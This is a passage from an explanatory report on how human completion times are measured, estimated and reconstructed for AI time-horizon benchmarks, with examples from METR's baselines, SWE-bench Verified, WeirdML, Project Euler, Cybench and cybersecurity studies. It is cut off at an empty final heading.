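The geometric mean suits completion times because they are roughly lognormal, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. METR estimates that using ordinary means would make its task times about 25% longer. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better.

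*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) deals with slow people differently. For its timed search and coding problems, it removed times more than two standard deviations from a task's mean and took the arithmetic mean of the rest. This rule can't remove anything when a task has five or fewer times, because none of them can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. METR's original suite had only three or four successful times for each HCAST or RE-Bench task that people had completed under timed conditions. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), some tasks have just one, and that person's time becomes the length of the task.

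### Newcomers and maintainers

Familiarity with a project can change completion times more than any of these choices. The repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81 comes from a comparison METR made on one of its own code repositories. METR timed the repository's maintainers and outside baseliners on recent issues, which are faults to fix or improvements to make. The maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could accept the solution as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first.

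| Issue | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Baseliner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an error caused by a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8: a missing step in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (baseliner did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11: simple comments to add to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Besides getting to know the code, the baseliners had to learn tools that the maintainers used every day. One had to find out what DVC was (a program for tracking data files).

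METR also gave the issues to three AI models, which did about as well as the baseliners' times would predict and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. OpenAI's o1, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. It should therefore almost always succeed at a 5-minute task, which issue 11 was by the maintainer's time, and usually fail at a 93-minute task, which it was by the baseliner's. It scored zero in all eight attempts at the issue. The match with the baseliners' times was far from perfect, since o1 scored 0.85 on average on the second part of issue 9, which took a baseliner 69 minutes.

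The baseliner's time is therefore the better measure of how difficult a task is for an AI agent, at least one that starts without knowledge of the project. The evidence is thin because it comes from four comparisons in one repository, made with AI models from 2024. Baseliners were often slow because they did not know the tools, whereas the AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. An AI agent that kept notes from months of work on a project would be more like a maintainer, so a baseliner's time might overstate how hard it would find the tasks.

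The maintainer's time is the right measure of how much work an AI system would save a team that knows its own code. On these four issues, two hours of a baseliner's time corresponded to 6 to 21 minutes of a maintainer's. A team that reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of its own work could overestimate the saving many times over.

No single conversion factor can correct for this, because familiarity probably matters less on longer tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to learn the code, whatever the task. Two tasks that take a maintainer 5 and 65 minutes would take the newcomer 65 and 125. The second task is 13 times as long as the first for the maintainer but only about twice as long for the newcomer. METR's issues show a similar pattern: issue 8 took a maintainer four times as long as the others in the table, but took a baseliner only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. However, the baseliner's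 solution to issue 8 was also the weakest. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that this kind of compression could make AI progress look faster or slower than it is, and calls for timing both kinds of people on the same tasks.

Researchers can also give newcomers some of the missing knowledge before timing starts. TasteVal paid each of its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before they saw the full task. This preparation brings their completion times closer to those of people already working in the field, but it cannot replace years spent with a particular codebase.

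### Why few long tasks have measured times

METR's January 2026 suite contains 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. Only 5 of the 31 have measured times, one fewer than before, and METR estimated the rest. The suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, all rated at eight hours, so these may be the five with measured times. If so, METR has no recorded time from anyone who worked on a task of that length until it was finished.

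The share of tasks with measured times has also fallen, from about 80% in the original suite (excluding the seconds-long SWAA tasks) to 59%, or 96 of 162, in the 2026 suite.

Rein says long tasks are harder to time because they need people with more specialised expertise, those people cost more, and attempts fail more often. METR's eight-hour limit and its bonuses also give a baseliner who expects a task to take 15 hours a strong reason to drop it. Suitable tasks are also scarce. According to a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained, and researchers had already spent several years of combined working time on the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench.

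Costs rise quickly with task length. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said the baselines cost over $150,000, not counting the tasks themselves. For *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, timing one person on each of 110 tasks would have cost an estimated $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, but the study did not do this.

A 40-hour task would cost far more. If METR wanted three successful baselines and half of all attempts failed, it would need six attempts. At the advertised rates, basic pay would come to $24,000 if everyone worked the full 40 hours. The three success bonuses would add $6,000 and the speed bonus $4,000, for a total of $34,000. Thirty such tasks would cost about $1 million, and skilled engineers might not agree to spend a week on a task they may well fail.

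Missing times matter most for the longest tasks, because the newest AI systems score in that range. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically overestimated or underestimated the length of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

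## Estimating times that nobody has measured

When nobody has timed a task, researchers can ask an expert or an AI model how long it would take, or reconstruct the time from people who have done similar work. Errors in these estimates matter most when they depend on task length, because they then distort the measured rate of AI progress. This happens, for example, if estimates are accurate for long tasks but far too low for short ones. The measured rate is still correct if every estimate is twice the true time.

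### Time bands from experts

Experts find it easier to choose a broad time band than an exact number of minutes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, uses such bands. Its tasks are real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects such as the plotting library matplotlib. Contractors placed each task in one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, or over 4 hours. They estimated how long the task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

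Kwa and colleagues used these bands to check whether METR's trend also appeared on another benchmark. They assigned each band the geometric mean of its two ends, so the 1-to-4-hour band became 2 hours. The top and bottom bands each have only one stated end. For the top band they chose an upper end of 16 hours, which hardly mattered because the band contained only three tasks. For the bottom band they used 3.9 minutes, which implies a lower end of 1 minute. A lower end of 5 minutes would have given 8.7 minutes.

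They then had baseliners do six of the tasks:

| Annotators' band | Time METR assigned | Baseliners' times |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, on four tasks |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | Between 2 and 3 hours, on two tasks |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | None |

The estimates for the two longer tasks were about right, but the four short tasks took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the estimated 3.9. The annotators' estimates may still be right for the engineer they had in mind, who already knew the code. Knowing the code saves proportionally more time on short repairs.

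On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for AI models from 2024 on METR's own suite. Between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, it grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.83 to 51 minutes, and sixfold on METR's suite, from 6.4 to 39 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues think the bands are a likely reason for the difference. A weak AI model succeeds only on the shortest tasks, so if the times assigned to those tasks are too low, its horizon is too low as well. A stronger model's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, whose times were roughly right. The trend therefore starts too low and rises too steeply. As a rough check, multiplying the horizons of the two weakest models by the error on the short tasks gives 7 and 10 minutes, close to the 6.4 and 8.6 minutes on METR's suite. The correction is based on only four timed tasks,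 so the close match may be partly luck.

Broad bands are good enough for sorting tasks into short and long, or for checking whether AI success falls as tasks get longer. They are less suitable for measuring how fast AI improves. The longest task in the 1-to-4-hour band can take four times as long as the shortest, and a time horizon that doubles every seven months takes 14 months to grow that much.

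### Estimates from trial runs and similar tasks

METR's own suite has always included some estimated times. Kwa and colleagues had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks in the original suite, so they estimated the times partly from how long people took on trial runs, which METR uses to check that a task works. Trial-run times do not count as baselines because many of the people on these runs were METR staff or worked under different conditions from baseliners. The estimates also drew on the recorded times of similar tasks. For example, one task family consists of building crossword puzzles of different sizes, so times for a small and a large puzzle would help in estimating the time for a medium-sized one.

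An estimated completion time is easiest to defend when it falls between recorded times for similar tasks. It is much weaker when the task is longer than any that people have been timed on, as is often the case for tasks without recorded times. If researchers overestimate how long these tasks take, while the recorded times for easier ones are about right or too low, AI progress will look faster than it is.

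In 2025, leaving out the tasks with estimated times hardly changed METR's main results, probably because AI models failed most of those tasks whatever length METR assigned. The estimates became more important once AI models began to succeed on long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote that the newest time horizons were much noisier than those of 2025, partly because long tasks more often have guessed times. Cotra gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

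Even that wide interval leaves out some uncertainty, because METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation with uncertain human times, including the estimated ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

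### Estimates by AI models

Most benchmarks have neither recorded times nor time bands. An AI model can estimate the missing times cheaply. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, tried this because there was no money to pay people.

In one WeirdML task, the solver gets 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some points in each set trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The solver has to train a program to recognise the shape. A program that is right 25% of the time is far easier to write than one that is right 95% of the time, so WeirdML's creator treated five score levels, from 25% to 95%, as separate targets, each with its own human completion time.

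According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, four AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated the time for each of the five levels on 17 tasks, which makes 340 estimates in all. The creator gave them:

- the full task description and the computer hardware available
- a description of the person, a median AI researcher working alone with internet access but no AI assistance
- the rules, including a limit of five scored submissions
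- programs that AI models had written for the task, with their output and scores

The AI models had to name the main difficulties first and then give a time for each level, with reasons.

By these estimates, the 50% time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months, which is between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and its more recent figure of about four.

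The individual horizons are much less trustworthy than the trend. The four AI models sometimes disagreed more than tenfold about the same target. The creator had also estimated times for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers, and those estimates were about a third of the models' at the 25% level and an eighth at the 95% level. The creator thinks the models overestimated the hardest targets, at least on those three tasks. The models estimated that some would take weeks or months, but a person with that much time could find a shortcut, such as labelling the data by hand or working out how it was generated.

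Adjusting all the times to match the estimates of WeirdML's creator cut the horizons to between a third and an eighth of their former length, but increased the doubling time only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The adjusted horizons were close to METR's, though the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence. Both sets of times are guesses, since nobody has timed a person on any WeirdML task.

GPT-5 had a shorter horizon on hard score levels than on easy ones. If tasks that take people equally long were equally hard for AI, the two horizons should have been about the same. Overestimated human times for the hard levels cannot explain the gap, because they would make the horizon there look longer, and the gap did widen after the adjustment. The creator suspects that some of the gap is real and that different things are hard for people and for AI models, though errors in the estimates may also contribute.

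Another problem is that showing the AI models other models' attempts may make their estimates of human time partly reflect AI difficulty. For example, if AI-written programs have difficulty reaching 90%, the estimated time for people may be longer as a result. Such estimates would be a poor basis for testing whether longer tasks are harder for AI, because some of the correlation between estimated time and AI difficulty would come from how the estimates were made.

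The natural way to test an AI estimator is on tasks that people have already been timed on, without showing it the times. Researchers should choose tasks whose times are unpublished, since published times may be in the AI model's training data. They should also report errors separately for short and long tasks, because an average over all lengths can hide the kind of error that distorted the SWE-bench Verified trend. An estimator that does well on one-hour tasks may still do badly on tasks that take a month.

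### Reconstructing the NanoGPT speedrun

Sometimes people have already done the work, but nobody recorded how long it took. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented improvements. METR wanted to know how much human work these improvements took so that it could compare the cost of progress by people with the cost of progress by AI agents.

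METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per one-percent gain in speed. Assuming a wage of $150 an hour, METR estimated a cost of about $2,500 per one-percent gain, but it stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

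The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but neither used recorded hours. Two very active contributors may also be faster than other contributors, or may remember their successes better than their failures.

The 16-hour figure probably does not apply to the whole history of the contest. Training became 33 times as fast, equivalent to about 350 successive one-percent cuts in training time. At 16 hours each, those cuts would take 5,600 hours and cost about $840,000. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the total human effort at $250,000. Unless that total leaves out part of the work, many of the gains must have taken much less than 16 hours per percent, most likely the early ones, when there was more to improve.

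### Whether dead ends count

The contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that did not work. Whether to count that time depends on the task. Suppose that testing an idea takes two hours and that one idea in eight works. A researcher will then need 16 hours on average to find one that works. The comparable human time is two hours if an AI agent's instructions include the working idea, and 16 hours if the agent has to find it.

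METR's AI agents had to find their own ideas, and their budgets of up to $10,000 per run also paid for failed experiments. A fair comparison therefore includes the time people would spend on ideas that fail. The best two agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people would need about 16 and 24 hours to achieve the same gains. Counting only the hours spent on ideas that worked would make the agents' results look much less valuable.

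Ordinary baselines count time spent on dead ends only if the baseliner eventually succeeds. If a baseliner tries two wrong repairs and then finds the right one, the recorded time covers all three, but if the baseliner gives up after the second, METR leaves the whole attempt out of the average. In the example above, suppose that baseliners stop after eight hours, which is enough for four tries. About 41% of them would find a working idea, and the task would be recorded as taking their average time of 4.7 hours, even though it takes 16 hours of work per success.

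Researchers can correct for this by adding up everyone's hours, including those of people who failed, and dividing by the number of successes. In the example this gives 16 hours again. But this method works only if people fail because the search is hard. Many of METR's baseliners failed for other reasons, and counting their hours would make the task look longer than it is.

The time spent on dead ends also depends on what people already know. If a contributor publishes a list of failed ideas, the next person can skip them, and the same improvement takes less time. A reconstructed time should therefore come with a date and a description of what people knew then.

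### Tasks too long to time

The longest tasks often have only estimated completion times. In January 2026, METR relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers both difficulty estimation and baselining. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge.

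Open-ended work is hard to estimate, even when it is short, because it has no natural end. A researcher could sketch a new AI test in an afternoon or spend two months refining it. A time estimate means little without a required level of quality, such as one of WeirdML's five score levels.

Researchers can estimate how long a very long task takes by timing people on its parts and adding up the results. This works for a job made up of separate pieces, such as labelling 1,000 images. It probably underestimates the time for the long tasks that METR cares about, in which an early mistake can undo later work and people have to keep the whole project in mind. Timing even a few people on the whole task would show how large the underestimate is.

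Researchers can also count steps instead of using human time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it takes to complete. Counting steps doesn't require baseliners, but the counts are hard to compare between tasks because renaming a file and choosing an experiment can each count as one step. The count also depends on who does the work, since one agent may write a program in a single action while another makes 20 small edits to reach the same result.

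## Taking times from programming, mathematics and security contests

Researchers can get human completion times cheaply from contests. Hundreds or thousands of people attempt the same problems, many of them are very skilled, and software usually checks the answers. Organisers log when each correct answer arrives, but most don't record when a person started on the problem or what else they were doing. Researchers have to infer both to turn a submission time into a completion time.

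### From submission times to working times

Codeforces, a large programming-contest website, publishes the standings of each contest. According to *Solvita* (2026), which tests AI models on contest problems, the standings contain accepted submissions, the number of problems solved, penalties, ranks and contestants' earlier ratings.

Suppose the judge accepts a contestant's solutions to three problems at 9, 31 and 74 minutes after the start. If the contestant worked on the problems one after another, the first took at most 9 minutes, the second at most 22 and the third at most 43. These are upper limits because the contestant may have taken a break or spent time on a fourth problem without solving it.

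The limits no longer hold if the contestant switched between problems. Suppose that after solving the first problem they spent 15 minutes on the third, got stuck, solved the second in 7 minutes, and then returned to the third and solved it in another 43. Subtraction gives 22 minutes for the second problem and 43 for the third, when they actually took 7 and 58.

Teams make the times harder to interpret. Three people can work on three problems at once, or they can spend an hour together on one problem, which takes three person-hours but appears in the log as one hour. The times also leave out failures, because someone who spends two hours on a problem without solving it has no completion time.

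Some organisers record a start time for each problem. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests, counts from when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server. This is much better than counting from the start of a contest that lasts several days, but the time still includes meals and sleep. A team that downloads everything on the first morning will also seem slow on whatever it attempts last.

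### What time limits tell researchers

A programming contest has two kinds of time limit. The contest's duration, perhaps two hours, limits how long people can work. Organisers also limit how long the submitted program can run on each problem, perhaps to two seconds, to reject inefficient methods. This running-time limit doesn't indicate how long a person needs to solve the problem, since a program that runs in one second may take three hours to devise.

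A contest's duration gives only the average time allowed per problem. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, has 15 questions in 180 minutes, or 12 minutes each. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days, or 90 minutes each. Contestants do not spend equal time on each problem, and many do not solve the hardest ones.

Researchers need further assumptions to estimate a separate time for each question. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa, who had taken the AIME four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times in between are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Because the times must add up to 180 minutes, they range from about 5 minutes to about 24.

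Kwa also adjusted the times for failure. He assumed that a strong contestant, who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, has a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 10% chance on the last. On another benchmark, METR divided human times by the success rate. Doing the same here would leave the first question at about 5 minutes and put the last at about 4 hours, longer than the whole exam. Most of the difference would come from the assumed success rates, which contribute a factor of about ten, compared with a factor of five from working time.

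### Why first-solve times are too short

First-solve time is the time from a contest's start, or a problem's release, to the first correct solution. It is often the easiest time to find, because organisers announce the first solver or award a prize. But it measures the fastest person or team, so it is likely to be shorter when more people compete.

Suppose that the natural logarithms of people's times on a problem follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78, a plausible spread for skilled people. About two-thirds of them then take between 0.46 and 2.2 times the median. On average, the fastest of 100 solvers is about 2.5 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. Multiplying 2.5 by 0.78 gives 1.95, and a difference of 1.95 in natural logarithms is a factor of about seven. For a problem with a median time of two hours, the first-solve times would be roughly as follows:

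| Number of solvers | Fastest time compared with the median | First-solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Three-tenths | 36 minutes |
| 100 | A seventh | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | A twelfth | 10 minutes |

All three rows describe the same problem, but it looks easier when more people solve it.

This bias can also exaggerate the differences between problems, because easy problems usually have more solvers. Suppose an easy problem has a median time of 30 minutes and 1,000 solvers, while a hard one has a median time of 5 hours and 10 solvers. Their first-solve times would be about 2.4 and 90 minutes. The hard problem takes ten times as long by median time but almost 40 times as long by first-solve time. An AI system whose time horizon moved from the easy problem to the hard one would appear to have improved almost 40-fold. The hard problem's ten solvers would probably be the best people in the contest,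 which would make the exaggeration smaller.

Researchers can correct for the number of solvers if they also know how much people's times vary. A better solution is to use the median time of everyone who solved the problem, if the log records when each person started.

### Comparing solve times with contest ratings

Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating after the contest, on the same scale as its ratings of contestants. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a contestant whose rating equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. A problem's rating therefore corresponds to the difficulty of an exam item, and its solve time corresponds to the item's time intensity. Comparing the two would show whether people are also less likely to solve the problems that take them longer.

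*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, makes a similar comparison. An AI model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each of 1,000 Codeforces problems. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the difficulty rating.

Those results support the AI model's estimates, but we can infer very little from them about how solve times relate to ratings. Two measures can each correlate fairly well with a third and still be almost unrelated. Given these two figures, the correlation between solve times and ratings could be anywhere from about −0.1 to nearly 1.

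Even a high direct correlation could partly reflect the contest's time limit, since a long but routine problem can get a high difficulty rating if many contestants run out of time.

### Fifty problems from Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing a program. Each answer is a single number. The site publishes new problems on a schedule and records the time from publication to each registered user's first correct answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used these times to measure time horizons on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

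Each problem's human completion time was the geometric mean of its five fastest solve times. Slower times are less trustworthy because the clock starts when the site publishes a problem. Someone who opens a problem two days later and solves it in an hour gets a time of 49 hours.

Even the five fastest solvers together are much faster than the typical solver. If the natural log of solving time has a standard deviation of 0.78, the geometric mean of their times would be about a fifth of the median among 100 solvers and a ninth among 1,000. Some may also have used AI, which would shorten their times further.

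The AI results came from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent mathematics problems. They covered 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside an agent program. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Holmes and Schmitt left out one configuration because MathArena had tried it on only seven problems, all of which the ordinary models had failed. Many older models attempted fewer than 50 problems because MathArena stopped testing them when their developers released successors.

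Holmes and Schmitt estimated time horizons with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that METR also uses, in which success falls as the logarithm of human time rises. They also fitted an exponential curve. These are the results for six of the models, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| AI model | 50% horizon, logistic | 80% horizon, logistic | 50% horizon, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.28 hours (2.74 to 10.14) | 1.35 hours | 4.07 hours |
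| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 hours (1.77 to 9.25) | 1.27 hours | 2.95 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.57 hours (1.75 to 5.03) | 1.30 hours | 3.23 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.82 hours (1.21 to 3.05) | 0.74 hours | 1.51 hours |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.72 hours (0.56 to 0.95) | 0.41 hours | 0.68 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 hours (0.03 to 0.15) | 0.04 hours | 0.12 hours |

The longest 50% horizon grew 47-fold in just under a year, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the fitted trend, the horizon doubled about every 75 days, but the fit uses only seven models. The top three models' horizons are also uncertain, because only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than those horizons. The 80% horizons are more reliable because more problems have human times near them.

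#### How the choice of solvers changes the horizon

Holmes and Schmitt repeated the analysis with different numbers of solvers. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon was 2.68 hours when they used only the fastest solver, 7.16 hours with the fastest ten and 107 hours with the fastest fifty. The horizon grew 40-fold from the first case to the last, although the average human time rose only about 12-fold.

The number of solvers used also changed the order of the AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the fastest five solvers (3.38 hours versus 2.57), but a shorter one with the fastest twenty (8.41 versus 9.16). Therefore, no single factor can convert horizons based on the fastest solvers into horizons based on typical solvers.

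Holmes and Schmitt suggest that horizons based on the fastest few solvers may be lower limits, because a fixed group of qualified people would take longer on average. This assumes that enough qualified people started each problem at publication and worked without stopping, but the site's records don't show whether they did.

People and AI models also worked under different rules. People could submit wrong answers and try again, while an AI model on its own could run code up to 200 times but submit only one answer. Some agent programs let the model submit several answers and learn whether each was right. GPT-5's horizon was 34 minutes on its own and 86 minutes inside one of these programs, but the two figures are not a controlled comparison because the number of attempts and other details also differed.

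#### Exponential or logistic decay

The exponential curve follows from assuming a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given none so far, stays the same throughout a problem. Each additional hour of work then multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. An AI model that succeeds on half of 4-hour problems should therefore succeed on about 71% of 2-hour problems and 25% of 8-hour ones.

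To test this, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six groups and compared each group's success rate with the curve. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The median R² was 0.92 across the 22 configurations with at least 24 problems. R² was 0.99 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

These values may somewhat overstate how well the exponential curve fits. Each fit had at most six points, and Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which the model solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The exponential horizon also depended on the number of groups. For GPT-5.4, it was 3.76 hours with five groups and 5.01 hours with eight.

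An exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, so its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. A logistic curve has an extra parameter for steepness, so this percentage can vary with the data. The logistic fits gave 32% for GPT-5.4 and 57% for GLM 5.1, whose success rate fell more sharply with task length than it would under a constant hazard rate.

Holmes and Schmitt consider the exponential curve a reasonable first description for most of the AI models. They don't think the fit proves that errors build up at a constant rate, because a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight rather than a long chain of similar steps. Both curves rank the models in much the same order, and 50 problems are too few to choose between the curves with confidence.

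#### How much AI models write on harder problems

Holmes and Schmitt also tested a prediction by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that AI effort grows faster than human effort as problems get harder. They measured AI effort as the number of tokens a model generated per correct answer, including tokens from failed attempts.

In 20 of 25 configurations, token use grew more slowly than human time. When human time doubled, GPT-5.4's token use rose by only about 56%. But the comparison covered only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, which excludes those the models struggled with most. AI models may also check their work too much on easy problems, which would make the increase look smaller.

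### First-solve times in Cybench

Security contests are often "capture the flag" contests, in which teams look for weaknesses in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 of these challenges that measures the difficulty of each by how long the first team took to solve it. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

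They had to reconstruct the times differently for each of four contests:

- For 17 Hack The Box challenges, they looked only at the eight teams that had solved everything, and took the earliest of those teams' times since the contest began. Another of the 4,493 teams may have been faster, and a simple challenge would look long if all eight teams left it until late.
- For 12 SekaiCTF challenges, they used automatic announcements on the chat service Discord and subtracted the time at which organisers had released each challenge.
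- For 9 Glacier challenges, they also used Discord announcements, but counted from the start of the contest because organisers had released everything at once.
- For 2 HKCert challenges, they relied on announcements that staff had written by hand.

One of the HKCert times depends on a guess about when the challenge was released. The announcement came 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start, but the organisers had released a second batch of challenges after 4 hours without saying which ones it contained. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the challenge was in the second batch because the organisers had labelled it easy, so they recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the true time is more than five times as long.

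In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models solved only challenges with short first-solve times. Eight models had one attempt at each of 40 challenges. Of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a challenge with a longer time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40. Each attempt was limited to 15 rounds of action, which may have made the cut-off at 11 minutes sharper by ruling out solutions that needed many steps.

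Models solved challenges with longer human times when they had more help. GPT-4o solved the one with the uncertain 52-minute time when the researchers broke each challenge into a series of questions. With three attempts and fuller control of the terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes.

The best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In April 2026, Anthropic reported results on 35 of the challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all of theirs, according to the summary in hugobowne's *Section 3*. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the best models. The benchmark also can't be used to measure the time horizon of a model that never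 fails, because the results don't show at what task length its success rate would start to fall.

### Time horizons in cybersecurity

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) also used contest times to estimate time horizons for cybersecurity, combining five benchmarks, including Cybench. It took most of the Cybench task lengths from first-solve times and used those times as reference points for AI-assisted estimates of how long the other contest tasks take. It found that the best AI models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software.

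In the comments, a reader objected that first-solve times come from the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the short horizon. If the fastest team takes between a seventh and a twelfth of the typical time, as in the illustration with 100 and 1,000 solvers, a 6-minute horizon becomes 42 to 72 minutes. First-solve bias alone could account for the gap with the software horizon, though Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task and limited the number of actions, which may have shortened the horizon too.

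A study from the same year found a horizon of about that length in a live contest. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest with 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges. They measured human time from first opening a challenge to giving the correct answer, and found a 50% horizon of about 1 hour of a median participant's effort. The horizon stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they changed what share of the top teams counted as experts. The AI agents were better prepared than those in Peters's study. The developers of the most successful agent, which solved 20 challenges, had spent about 500 hours designing it.

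Later studies relied more on professionals than on contest records. Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit research group in Australia, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Its 2026 study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes its own collection of security tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

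| Study | Main source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | First-solve times and AI-assisted estimates | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov, 2025 | Contest logs | About 1 hour at 50% | Not estimated |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Professional security experts | About 3 hours at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Timed experts and expert estimates | 16 minutes at 80%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

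The horizons are hard to compare because the studies used different success levels, tasks and AI models. A horizon also depends on how much text the model may process. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million.

AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. Two models released after its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. The collection contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

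## How noisy human times are, and what the noise does

If METR times one skilled person on a task that typically takes two hours, a result of 45 minutes or five hours would not be unusual. METR measured this spread in its March 2026 research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Errors of that size make any one AI system's time horizon uncertain, especially if the system can do the longest tasks in the suite. They affect the measured rate of AI progress much less, unless they depend on task length.

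### How far off a recorded time can be

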